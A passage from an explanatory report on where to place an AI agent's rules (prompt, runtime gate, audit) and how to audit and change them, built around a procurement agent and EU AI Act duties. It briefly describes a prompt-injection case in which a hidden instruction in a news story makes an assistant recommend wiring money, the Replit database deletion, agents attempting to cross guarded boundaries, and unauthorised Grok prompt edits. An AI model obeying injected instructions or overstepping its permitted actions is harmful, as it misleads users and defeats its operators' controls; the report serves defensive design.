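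Kumar and Jha open with an invented case that shows how hard the translation can be. An assistant at a financial firm drafts emails for client managers. An attacker hides an instruction in a news story, the assistant adds a recommendation that the client wire money to a certain account, and a busy manager sends the email. Kumar and Jha say the firm lacked a rule that news may inform a summary but may not lead to recommendations for action. They say this rule would take two lines in their notation.

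The two lines would be easy to write but hard to enforce, because software would have to recognise a recommendation and establish that it came from the news story and not from the client's file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes tracing information through a language model as an open problem. For now, software has to assume, as FORGE does, that an output may depend on everything the model has read, so the rule could block every recommendation in an email that also mentions the news. The firm could instead require a compliance officer to review any draft that contains bank details, which software can detect fairly easily. That review would probably have stopped this attack, but the assistant could still pass on a hidden recommendation to sell shares.

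## How to decide which requirement goes where

Once a company has written down its procurement rules, it has to decide where each one goes. A rule can go into the prompt, into software that blocks bad orders, or to people who review the results, and some rules need all three. Baracaldo, of IBM Research, and Koch each propose a method for deciding.

### Precise rules, vague rules and "Pretty Please"

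Baracaldo considers both how precise a rule is and how firmly it is enforced. A list of forbidden words is precise, while "prevent hateful speech" is vague. Enforcement is hard if ordinary software applies the rule the same way every time, and soft if it depends on a model that may get it wrong. Three combinations matter most.

| Region | Rule | Enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Precise | Hard | Software finds social security numbers by their pattern and removes them |
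| Stochastic | Vague | Soft, because nothing harder exists | Developers adjust a model while it runs so that it flatters users less |
| Pretty Please | Precise | Soft, although something harder exists | A prompt asks an agent not to change a database |

Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement for every rule precise enough to allow it, and advises against Pretty Please, which led to the Replit deletion. In another region, called semi-stochastic, software splits a task into small steps, checks the model's work on each, and has the model repeat a step if necessary. The paper mentions five regions but describes only these four, none of which combines a vague rule with hard enforcement.

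A team also has to choose where in the system to enforce a rule, for example in the model or at the tool call. Baracaldo counts a model and its prompt as one layer of protection, however many rules the prompt contains.

Relying on the model to obey rules in its prompt is tempting because anyone can write them there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that 5 of the 14 policy layers it classifies in commercial products work this way. It also finds that deterministic engines enforce developers' rules, while end users' rules stay in prompts because the stronger mechanisms require programming skills or administrator rights. The head of procurement's EUR 5,000 limit could therefore end up in a prompt because she can't write Rego, a policy language.

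### Koch's tuple and six criteria

Koch's method has five steps. The team extracts the objective from a standard or company policy, rewrites it in a fixed form, scores how well software could enforce it at runtime, assigns it to one or more layers, and specifies the evidence and the owner. The fixed form is a tuple, an ordered list of seven items:

```text
κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩
```

Koch writes out only the vendor rule this way. The other two columns below fill in the same fields for the approval and ranking rules.

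| Field | Approved vendors | Approval above EUR 5,000 | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a`: actor | Procurement agent | Procurement agent | Procurement agent |
| `x`: action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order | Rank suppliers |
| `r`: resource or effect | Vendor record | Cost centre's budget | Choice of supplier |
| `φ`: precondition | Vendor is on the approved list | Purchase costs EUR 5,000 or less, or the manager has approved it | Ranking is fair |
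| `δ`: decision | Allow or deny | Allow or escalate | Unclear |
| `ε`: evidence | Signed trace of the decision | Approval token, requester and time | Audit reports, explanations and a list of exceptions |
| `o`: owner | Procurement | Procurement | Procurement |

The entry "Ranking is fair" in the last column only repeats the rule, so software has no condition to test and no basis for allowing or denying anything.

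Koch then gives six criteria for judging whether a rule suits a runtime check. The paper rates the vendor and approval rules high and the ranking rule low, without scoring each criterion. Going through them one at a time gives roughly this result:

| A runtime check suits a rule if ... | Vendors | Approval | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: someone must prevent the harm before the action | Yes | Yes | Partly |
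| Observability: software has the necessary facts beforehand | Yes, with a current list | Yes, with complete order records | No |
| Determinacy: the rule is crisp | Yes | Yes, once "purchase" has a definition | No |
| Judgement: the rule needs little social or ethical judgement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reversibility: mistakes are hard to undo | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Evidence: the log can show clearly what happened and who was responsible | Yes | Yes | Only in part |

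Koch calls the six criteria heuristic and gives them no weights or pass mark. The text also adds a condition that is not among the six, which is that people can tolerate the intervention in daily work. This condition matters for purchasing, because a rule that sends every order of printer paper to a manager would be bad even if it were perfectly clear.

The method has four layers. The governance layer contains the objective, its owner, thresholds and exceptions. In the design-time layer, the team decides which tools and credentials the agent gets. The runtime layer checks actions before they take effect, and the assurance layer covers logs, audits and incident reviews. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

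### Placing the three rules

Under Baracaldo's framework, deterministic code should enforce the rule that the agent may order only from approved vendors, at a point that every order must pass, because the rule is precise and a program can compare a vendor number with a list. Koch applies the rule in two layers. At design time, the company limits the agent to a directory of approved vendors, and at runtime, software checks the vendor number before creating an order. The runtime check is easier to get right if the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials.

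The same reasoning mostly applies to the approval rule. A person makes the final decision, but software can decide whether to ask that person. Stating the limit only in the prompt would be an example of Pretty Please. Koch assigns the limit to a runtime gate that checks both the amount and the approver's identity.

The methods differ on fair ranking. Because the rule is vague, Baracaldo's framework would put it in stochastic enforcement, perhaps with a second model that judges each ranking. Koch instead relies on the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. For example, the procurement department could fix the weights for price, delivery and warranty in advance and later audit a sample of rankings.

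A model could help with the audit but shouldn't make the final decision. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) cites an experiment in which a strong model acting as a judge gave the same verdict only about two thirds of the time after the experimenters swapped the order of two answers. A judge with this weakness might favour whichever quote it reads first. Handschuh and colleagues suggest asking in both orders and accepting the verdict only if it is the same each time.

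In the ranking rule, "contestable" can mean specifically that every ranking has a stored explanation and that a named person answers challenges. Software can block an order if the explanation is missing, but it can't check whether the explanation is good. So it makes sense to split the rule into separate requirements before deciding where each one goes.

The two methods also miss different things. A ban on suspended vendors is precise, so Baracaldo's two properties point to a hard check even if the company records suspensions only in emails. Koch's observability criterion would catch this problem, but Koch says less about which soft mechanisms can help with vague rules.

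Ordinary code may be able to enforce most requirements. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined 126 requirements for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and that 88 of the 93 needed only simple checks. The rest mostly concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a procedure, or common sense. When the enforceable requirements were only in the prompt, agents violated them in 20% to 78% of tasks.

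The 74% is probably too high for agents in general. Hong and colleagues chose two of the three rule sets because their rules were verifiable, while 61% of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed had no stated safety or security rules. Only 34 of the 57 medical rules, which a language model wrote, were enforceable.

Handschuh and colleagues offer a rival guide, in which the first question is whether a company needs enforced rules at all. They compared a model that applied rules from its prompt with a model combined with a rule engine. In simulated intake interviews with up to 48 questions, the model alone decided at least 58 of 60 cases correctly, about as many as the combination. With 64 questions it got 39 of 60 right, and with 96 only 31, while the combination made no mistakes. This suggests that a prompt can be accurate enough for a few rules. But they also call for enforced rules whenever an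 agent acts and some actions must never happen, so the vendor rule would need a check even if it were the company's only rule.

### A check that missed the order

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reduce the criteria to four questions:

- Can software observe the event before or as it happens?
- Is the rule clear enough to automate?
- Can software intervene early enough without defeating the task?
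- Can someone reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

A rule is a candidate for a runtime check if the relevant behaviour can be observed, the rule is clear enough to test, and the check can run in time. If a rule fails any of these conditions but the evidence survives, it should be checked mainly by audit. People should judge rules that depend on contested values, such as fair ranking.

A rule can pass all four questions and still fail because of how a developer builds the check. In an example from Koch and Wellbrock, the procurement agent retrieves an outdated vendor record and sends a valid-looking order to an unapproved supplier. The system has a check against the list of approved vendors, but the check is not tied to the order the agent sends. Koch and Wellbrock call this "under-binding".

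Suppose the agent looks up a vendor at 9:00 and finds it approved. Procurement suspends the vendor at 9:30, and the agent sends the order at 10:00. A log would show a successful vendor check followed by an order, which looks fine unless someone compares the times. To prevent this, the gate has to check the vendor number in the outgoing order against the current list immediately before sending, and send exactly the order it checked.

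The opposite mistake is "over-binding". In another of their examples, a coarse rule blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including one the company needs in an emergency. Both systems check vendors in the right layer, so a team that records only "vendor rule: runtime" would not notice either fault.

### Clear in most cases, vague at the edge

Suppose a cost centre bought desks for EUR 2,800 last week and now wants chairs for EUR 3,000 from a different vendor. Clause A-2 counts each vendor separately, so these are two purchases and neither needs approval. But if the desks and chairs are for the same meeting room, a manager might reasonably regard them as one purchase of EUR 5,800.

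Both methods put a whole rule in one place, but here it would be better to place the cases separately. If a single order exceeds EUR 5,000, it needs approval under any definition of "purchase". If the cost centre's orders this quarter, including the new one, total EUR 5,000 or less, the new order needs no approval under any reasonable definition. Software can decide both cases. Otherwise, it can return "unknown" and ask someone in procurement whether the orders belong together.

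Handschuh and colleagues call this pattern "Division by Competence", in which rules settle the cases they can and the rest go to a model or a person. They advise against using the model's own confidence to choose which cases to pass on. They haven't yet measured how well the pattern works. For a cost centre that spends EUR 5,000 every week, nearly all orders would be "unknown", so the cruder definition in clause A-2 might be better.

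Such edges are easy to overlook when scoring a rule from its text. In the instruction files that Zheng and colleagues studied, 9.4% of the rules about things software could observe depended on the current task. One such rule prohibited updating software packages "without approval". A team that scores "approval" as a clear-cut condition may later find that nobody has decided who can give it.

### A number in place of a judgement

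A team can also make a vague rule enforceable by replacing it with something measurable. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software can't reliably recognise an explicit request, so they suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation".

This changes the rule in two ways. A customer who writes "please refund my hotel" has asked explicitly but gets nothing. The agent could also write "reply with the word compensation and I can pay you", which breaks the original rule but satisfies the substitute. Hong and colleagues describe the substitute as weaker but more precise, and treat the choice as a trade-off between the effort of building the check and the risk that remains.

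An obvious substitute for fair ranking is "put the lowest total price first". Software could check this rule perfectly, but it would put a supplier first for being EUR 10 cheaper even if it delivered three months later. A rule that no vendor may receive more than 40% of orders would measure how evenly the company spreads its business, and could force the agent to prefer a worse quote. Koch uses the term "policy fidelity" for whether a control preserves the policy's original meaning or narrows it into a misleading heuristic.

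Even the EUR 5,000 limit is a stand-in for "large", since its purpose, according to clause A-2, is to keep large commitments with the budget holder. A three-year subscription at EUR 200 a month commits the company to EUR 7,200, but a check that counts only the orders placed within thirty days would let it through.

Using a substitute for a rule is often worthwhile, as long as the rule's owner knows what it changes. Before adopting one, the team can write down a few cases where the substitute and the original give different answers, and ask the owner whether the substitute's answers are acceptable. The original should stay in the specification, with the substitute listed as a partial check. If the team overwrites the original, an auditor will later find that the ranking complies with the price rule, but will find no record that it was meant to be fair.

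### One rule in several places

A rule often needs to be in several places. The approval limit, for example, belongs in both the runtime gate and the prompt. A rule may also apply to several tools. If the gate covers only `create_purchase_order` and somebody later adds a tool that changes existing orders, the agent could order chairs for EUR 3,000 and then raise the order to EUR 8,000 without approval.

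*AgenTest* (2026) describes software that looks for such gaps. The software extracts business rules from an agent's prompt and tool definitions, links them to operations, and then checks whether the wording of each rule also applies to operations it wasn't linked to. It relies on a language model for much of this, so a person should review what it finds.

The more familiar problem is that copies of a requirement diverge. If the prompt states a limit of EUR 5,000 and the gate uses EUR 8,000, the agent may ask for approval of a EUR 6,000 order or place it without asking, and the gate will allow either. If the two figures are swapped, the gate will block the order. The company's protection therefore depends on the gate, and the prompt mostly affects the number of unnecessary approval requests and blocked calls.

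The simplest remedy is for the company to store the amount once and have software insert it into the prompt at the start of each run and supply it to the gate for each order. Hong and colleagues note that a team could also remove enforced rules from the prompt. A shorter prompt may help the agent follow the remaining rules, but the agent would then learn about the limit only when the gate blocks an order. They say this trade-off has received little attention.

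If the prompt and the gate take a value from the same file and someone types 50,000 there instead of 5,000, both will be wrong but will still match. A test should therefore take its expected result from the approved clause, not the shared file.

Generating the copies with a language model also risks changing the gate when the rule hasn't changed. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) splits each sentence into decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose before it produces Rego. Even with this structure and automatic checks, repeated runs on the same sentence can yield different code. A team should therefore review and store one version, and regenerate it only after the clause changes.

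When copies of a requirement diverge, the model needs to be told which one takes precedence. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), whose experiment Abdo and Brom cite, found that one sentence giving existing code precedence over an outdated instruction file raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. For a spending limit, the sentence should give precedence to the approved clause. The sentence only instructs the model, so engineers still have to correct the gate themselves.

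### Do the methods lead to better placement?

Nobody has shown that teams place rules better with either method. Koch describes the work as a position and a method without empirical validation, and Baracaldo reports no trial of the framework with developers. Koch and Wellbrock offer the untested proposition that rules which pass their questions on observation, clarity and timing benefit more from runtime checks than from prompts alone. Results from Hong and colleagues, among others, make this plausible, but even if it is true, a team that fills in the tables may still choose the wrong mechanism.

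It's also unclear whether two teams would give the same answers. Koch and Wellbrock call for tests of this, and Hong and colleagues settled borderline classifications by discussion. Researchers could give several teams the same fifty requirements, have half the teams use a method, and compare the teams' placements and the violations that follow.

Direct comparisons of where to put a requirement are rare and small. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a 278-word rules file with a gate that blocked forbidden requests. Three coding agents faced situations such as having a request refused when there was also an old route marked "do not use". In 90 steps with the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary three times without the file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. These numbers are too small to show whether the file made a difference. Because of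 a script error, the file was never tested without the gate at three of the four boundaries, so the experiment also can't show what the file would have achieved alone.

The clearest effect came from ordinary coding tasks. One rule in the file required agents to do exactly what the task specified, and another required them to add keys that prevent the same request from taking effect twice. Three of four agents prioritised the task. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the keys, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri had written those tests assuming that the task takes precedence, and had not noticed the conflict between the two rules before the experiment.

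## Auditing and changing an agent's requirements

Suppose the procurement agent bought conference tables for EUR 7,000 on 12 March, when purchases above EUR 5,000 needed approval. In October, an auditor picks out this order and asks four questions:

- Which approval rule was in force on 12 March?
- Who had approved that rule?
- Did anything apply the rule to this order?
- What did the system decide?

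A requirement is auditable if an outsider can answer these questions from records, without relying on what the engineers remember. Some laws require such records, but a company would want them anyway after an expensive mistake.

### The record of one purchase

The answers depend on where the company wrote the rule. The table assumes that the rule is in only one place and that nobody has set up extra logging.

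| Place | Rule in force | Who approved it | Applied to this order? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text in version control, if the team keeps it there | Only the author of the edit | Unclear, unless the model mentioned the rule | None, only a request to the manager or no request |
| Tool schema | The tool definition, if somebody kept a copy | Whoever maintains the tool, perhaps a supplier | A rejected call, if the agent tried one | An error message |
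| Orchestration code | The exact condition, if the auditor knows which release was running | The author and reviewer of the code | A used approval, if there was one | No separate record |
| Runtime policy | The policy's name, but perhaps not its version | The author and reviewer of the policy file | Yes, the log shows a check | "Allow", "deny" or "escalate" |
| Separate document | The clause and its version | The clause's owner | No record | No record |

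If the manager approved the tables, the approval system will probably show it, wherever the rule was specified. The rule's location matters more when there is no approval. If the rule was kept only in the prompt, the auditor can't tell whether it was missing that day, the model ignored it, or the model treated the tables as two purchases. A policy engine's log at least shows that a check ran and allowed the order, although Microsoft's default log leaves out the amount.

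The approval gate shown earlier doesn't log the orders it lets through, although a developer could easily add a log. An old tool schema can be harder to recover. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of Model Context Protocol servers, reports that the protocol's registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so the auditor couldn't look up the March limit there.

The separate document answers the first two questions best and the other two not at all, so the auditor needs a link between the document and the run. Song proposes two records for this. A release manifest lists the exact versions of the contract, prompts, model, tool schemas and other parts that the team deployed together. A run manifest connects one run to its release, inputs, tool responses and control decisions. For the tables, the combined record could look like this:

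```text
Time:      12 March, 10:42
Release:   procurement-agent 31
Rule:      A-2, version 3
Call:      create_purchase_order, vendor V-221, EUR 7,000
Evidence:  catalogue price with tax; no other orders in thirty days
Decision:  escalate
Approval:  cost-centre manager, 11:15
Order:     sent 11:16
```

Someone could still alter this record later. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes a proxy between the agent and its tools that checks each call against a signed authorisation and links the log entries in a chain:

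```text
h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)
```

Here `r_i` is the new entry, `h_(i-1)` is the fingerprint of the chain so far, and `H` is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. If someone changes EUR 7,000 to EUR 4,000 in the March entry, the fingerprints from that entry onward no longer match the copies that an outside service has timestamped. The log can hold a fingerprint in place of a confidential value, and the company can disclose the value if an auditor asks. Racioppi acknowledges that the operator could still suppress an entry before the next timestamp. The system is under construction, and the paper reports no measurements.

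### Lowering the limit to EUR 3,000

Requirements are governable here if the people responsible for them can find, decide, change and withdraw them. For example, the finance department might want to lower the approval limit from EUR 5,000 to EUR 3,000.

Clause A-2 names the head of procurement as its owner, so the company first has to settle whether finance may make this decision without her. It also has to decide whether orders from before the change count towards the thirty-day total. If they do, a cost centre that spent EUR 2,500 with a vendor last week now needs approval to buy EUR 900 of printer paper from the same vendor.

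If the company has written the limit in all the places discussed so far, people then have to update the following artefacts.

| Artefact | Who can change it | What happens if they forget |
|---|---|---|
| Clause A-2 | Head of procurement | An engineer may later "correct" the other copies back to EUR 5,000 |
| Behaviour contract, if it repeats the amount | Head of procurement | Graders judge runs by the old limit |
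| Prompt and instruction files | Whoever maintains the agent's text | The agent tries to place a EUR 4,000 order without asking |
| Tool schema | The tool's maintainer, perhaps a supplier | The order tool still accepts EUR 4,000 |
| Approval gate | A developer | The gate lets a EUR 4,000 order through without approval |
| Rego policy | An engineer with access to the policy | The engine allows a EUR 4,000 order |
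| Tests | An engineer | The tests may pass with either limit |
| Approval system | Its administrator | It may reject requests below EUR 5,000 as unnecessary |

The Rego policy shown earlier contains the amount twice, in the rule that allows orders and in the rule that escalates them. If the engineer changes only the "allow" rule, a EUR 4,000 order matches neither rule and the engine denies it without asking a manager. If the engineer changes only the "escalate" rule, the order matches both, and Rego reports an error because a verdict can't have two values. Microsoft's specification treats an error as a denial. Both mistakes hold up legitimate purchases, but people will notice them quickly. Forgetting to change either number is worse, because the old amount still applies and nothing appears to be wrong.

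The old tests may not reveal this either. An order for EUR 7,200 needs approval under both limits, and one for EUR 900 needs it under neither. Only an order between EUR 3,000 and EUR 5,000 can show whether the change has taken effect. Song wants the owner to issue a new version of the contract before anyone changes the implementation. The team then updates the test scenarios, which should fail until the engineers update the implementation.

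When an order has to pass several checks, the lowest limit applies. A reduction takes effect as soon as one check that covers every order has the new limit, while an increase takes effect only when every check has it. The company should update the approval gate before the prompt. Agents that are already running may still have the old limit in their context, but the gate will stop their oversized orders.

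### Another meaning of "governability"

Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, uses "governability" differently, to mean whether people or software can detect a model's error before the model commits to an output, and can then correct it. Governability in this sense can be measured for a given model on a particular kind of task.

Ruddell looked for warning signs in the internal activity of small models while they generated answers. Of the three instruction-following models suitable for this test, two showed no warning signs before a wrong answer. The third, Phi-3-mini, showed one 57 tokens (pieces of words) in advance when it always chose the most likely next token. When it chose tokens with some randomness, the detection rate fell from 100% to 34%. Ruddell calls the evidence preliminary, and results from three small models don't establish how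 common the problem is.

A company can have one kind of governability without the other. Finance may be able to change its limit within an hour even if no warning signs appear before the model miscalculates the tax. Clear warning signs are also little help if nobody can find the limit. The approval gate doesn't depend on these signs because it checks the proposed order, not the model's internal activity.

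### Changes that nobody meant to make

Finance knows that it is changing a requirement, but other changes can alter how the agent applies a rule without anyone thinking of them as requirement changes.

A new model can change how an agent applies its requirements. *AI Assurance* (2026) says that providers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release, and warns that a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly or interpret ambiguous phrases differently. If a rule requiring approval above a certain price is only a sentence in the prompt, a new model can change which purchases need approval. For example, the old model may have added delivery costs to the price while the new one leaves them out. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that ordinary change control misses such cases because a provider's release is not a change made by the company.

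A hosted model may also change while its name stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Database and authentication functions were stable across models, but structured data formats varied more. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suggest a silent update, but the failure could also have been chance, since identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. Even a format change could matter in purchasing. If a new model writes EUR 7,000 as "7.000", as is usual in German, a program may read it as seven euros.

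Tools are another source of unintended changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which collected successive versions of 515 servers, found that some updates change only a tool's description, which is enough to change how the model uses the tool. *Same Name, Different Server* found that 40.6% of servers with several versions had changed meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 4.2% of cases, the address led to a different host, and installed clients had no way to learn of the change.

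An update can also give an agent new powers while keeping every old call valid. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a mobile-automation server that added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The most concerning changes in that study came from only six servers, so the problem may be uncommon. Comparing schemas would reveal the new arguments, but not a change in the code behind an unchanged schema. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of a database tool that changed data in its supposedly read-only mode, while a later version rejected the same call.

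A change in data can also change a rule's effect. If the catalogue's supplier switches from prices with tax to net prices, a limit of EUR 3,000 will allow prices of up to EUR 3,570 including 19% tax, but the edit histories of the clause, prompt and code will show no change.

A team that edits its own prompt can also change more than it intended. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that told Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic found no problem in weeks of testing and released the change on 16 April 2026. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. They found that the instruction caused a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. This is more direct evidence than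 most that an instruction about one behaviour can affect another, although a 3% drop on one test is modest.

### Testing, releasing and rolling back

The usual remedy is to treat all these changes as new releases of the agent. If a provider forces a company to move to another model, Song requires the team to record the replacement in a new release manifest and repeat the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of tests automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval system or a large part of the underlying documents changes. The company then accepts the update or returns to the previous version.

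Each important rule needs its own test result. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its functional tests, produce the right format every time and have no security violations. If it misses any threshold, the update goes to review. The procurement agent's contract also sets separate thresholds for safety and quality. In Song's approach, when the agent fails in real use, experts turn the failure into a permanent test, which nobody may drop just to get a release through.

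*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for comparing two versions:

```text
D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)]
```

Here `x` is a request and `g_t(x)` is the kind of outcome that version `t` chooses, such as placing the order or asking a manager. `D` is the probability that the next version chooses a different one. If the outcome differs for 6 of 200 saved requests, `D` is 0.03. Five of the six might be orders of printer paper that the new version needlessly sends to a manager, and the sixth a EUR 4,000 order that it places without approval. `D` counts these changes equally, so someone has to read all six. `D` also excludes cases where both versions place the order but the new one sends it to the wrong vendor. Because models vary from run to run, the team should run the old version twice on the same requests to see how much of `D` is due to chance.

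A staged release, which gives the new version only part of the work at first, limits the damage from faults that the tests miss, but it is less good at finding rare faults. Suppose the agent handles 400 purchase requests a month, and one in twenty is for between EUR 3,000 and EUR 5,000. If the new version gets 5% of the requests, it will handle about one purchase in that range in the first month, whereas a test of the new limit would take minutes.

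AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* combines these methods. AWS sells most of the tools it recommends, but the guidance is a useful statement of what the industry currently regards as good practice. AWS advises teams to keep prompts, configurations and tool permissions under version control with documented owners, test every change before release, introduce it in stages, and be able to return to a known good version within minutes. At the lowest of AWS's five levels of maturity, prompts are in application code and changes go straight into use without tests or a version history. AWS also warns against editing settings by hand in each environment, because the test and live systems then stop matching. The guidance contains no figures on how many companies reach each level or how much doing so helps them.

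AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP03 Maintain comprehensive specifications for agents and agentic systems* also recommends specifying each agent's purpose, limits and escalation paths, and warns of documents that describe "yesterday's behavior". AWS recommends making the documentation and the configuration the same artefact. This prevents two copies from diverging, but it removes the independent statement that Arora and colleagues want.

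Rolling back a tool server can also change what an agent's requests do. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* found that a request giving only a name creates a private repository in version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server but a public one in version 1.3.0. A team that rolls back because of an unrelated fault could therefore have its agent publish code that should have stayed private. Requests that asked for a private repository worked the same way in both versions, so an agent should state such choices instead of relying on defaults.

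Restoring all parts together avoids incompatible combinations, but it can also undo a change the team wanted to keep. Suppose release 32 contains both the EUR 3,000 limit and a new model. If the model proves unreliable and an engineer restores release 31, the limit also goes back to EUR 5,000. The team could avoid this by releasing the limit separately before changing the model. A rollback changes only future behaviour, so the company still has to cancel any orders that the faulty version placed.

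### The edit to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. Grok did not place orders or change business records, so the case is relevant only to how prompts are controlled.

In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and had "circumvented" its review process for prompts. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

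Other sources confirm much of this. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) describes the off-topic replies, including one to the computer scientist Jen Golbeck, who had asked about a photo from a dog show. She concluded from the near-identical answers that someone had hard-coded the response. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed the change, and xAI lists a public repository of Grok's prompts. But the claim that the edit was unauthorised and bypassed review comes from xAI. The company didn't name the person or explain how the change got through, so the public still doesn't know who approved it.

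In a similar case in February, according to Fortune (2025), an employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. The instruction was to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could see the prompt and noticed the instruction, and xAI removed it.

Publishing the prompts worked less well after the May incident. In July, Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed an update to other code that had brought in outdated instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. Willison found that a sentence xAI blamed for the replies was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI updated the published prompts by hand, so they could differ from those in use. He recommended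 publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Reviewers who check only prompt edits will also miss instructions that arrive through changes to other code. To catch those, someone has to check the complete text that the model receives.

### Urgent fixes

Every additional approval can delay an urgent fix. Suppose the company learns on a Friday evening that one of its approved vendors is fraudulent, while the head of procurement is on a long flight. If every change needs her signature and a full set of tests, the agent may keep ordering from that vendor all weekend.

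She can prevent this by approving emergency measures in advance. The engineer on duty could be allowed to suspend a vendor, lower a limit or stop all orders, but not to add a vendor or raise a limit. Song's example agent, which publishes product reviews, has a switch that turns off automatic publication. Returning to a release that the company has already approved need not require a new decision. In Racioppi's proposal, the person who authorised the agent can revoke that authority with a signed order. They can also approve a blocked or escalated action afterwards, which adds a signed record without altering the original log.

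Approval may not be the main cause of delay. Another fault in Claude Code repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. Anthropic released this fault on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April, after taking more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An extra hour for approval would have made little difference. Human and automated code reviews had also missed the fault, so approval cannot replace good tests and monitoring.

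The objection is stronger when an urgent fix would loosen a rule. If a factory has stopped and the new limit blocks the order for a EUR 4,000 spare part, somebody may want to raise the limit immediately. But an authorised buyer can order the part by hand, so the company doesn't have to change the agent's limit.

Some proposals go too far for ordinary purchasing. *Recursive Governance* proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new version of the model, until the agent passes validation again. It allows no exceptions for the two highest risk tiers. This may be reasonable for an agent that can move millions, but it is excessive for one that buys office supplies. If the old model remains available for a few months, the team can test the new version while the agent keeps using the old one.

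Engineers making emergency changes also have to account for the automatic controls. At AWS's fourth level of maturity, software restores the approved configuration whenever it detects a difference. If the engineer lowers the limit to zero on Friday evening without recording this as an approved temporary setting, the software could raise it back to EUR 3,000 within minutes.

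## What regulators ask for

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, doesn't specify whether an agent's limits belong in a prompt, a policy file or a separate document, and it has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act covers AI systems whatever their design, and that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system.

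The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that builds a procurement agent for its own staff is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses the system. The provider must manage risks, write technical documentation, make logging and human oversight possible, and protect the system from attack. It can choose where to write the agent's requirements, but it must show that it has fulfilled these duties, and some places provide much better evidence of this than others.

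### Is a procurement agent high-risk?

Most procurement agents probably aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the classification depends on what a system is used for. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), or has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks or critical infrastructure. The nearest category in Nannini and colleagues' overview is an accounting agent that compares invoices with purchase orders and triggers payments. They consider it high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness.

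Annex III also covers employment and access to self-employment, so the agent may become high-risk if the company lets it rank freelance translators as well as chair suppliers, even if nobody changes its code. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of someone else's agent in this way becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Even a team with a low-risk agent therefore has a reason to write down what the agent is for. Nannini and colleagues warn that a general statement such as "not intended for high-risk use" is not enough if the agent's tools make such use easy. They recommend excluding high-risk use in the contract and blocking it in software. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on the classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026, but had not done so by April.

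The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the high-risk duties. An annotated copy of *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Papers written before the change, such as the one by Kaptein and colleagues, give August 2026.

Some duties apply to ordinary procurement agents too. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, and a salesperson who receives an email from the agent may not realise that an AI sent it. The company should therefore require the agent to identify itself as an AI in every message. The prompt could contain this rule, but software that adds a fixed line to each email is more dependable. Data protection law also applies, because the names and addresses of vendors' staff are personal data.

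### What could serve as evidence

The table shows what evidence each kind of text could contribute if the company uses its agent to rank freelancers and the high-risk duties apply.

| Duty | Prompt | Policy file | Separate document |
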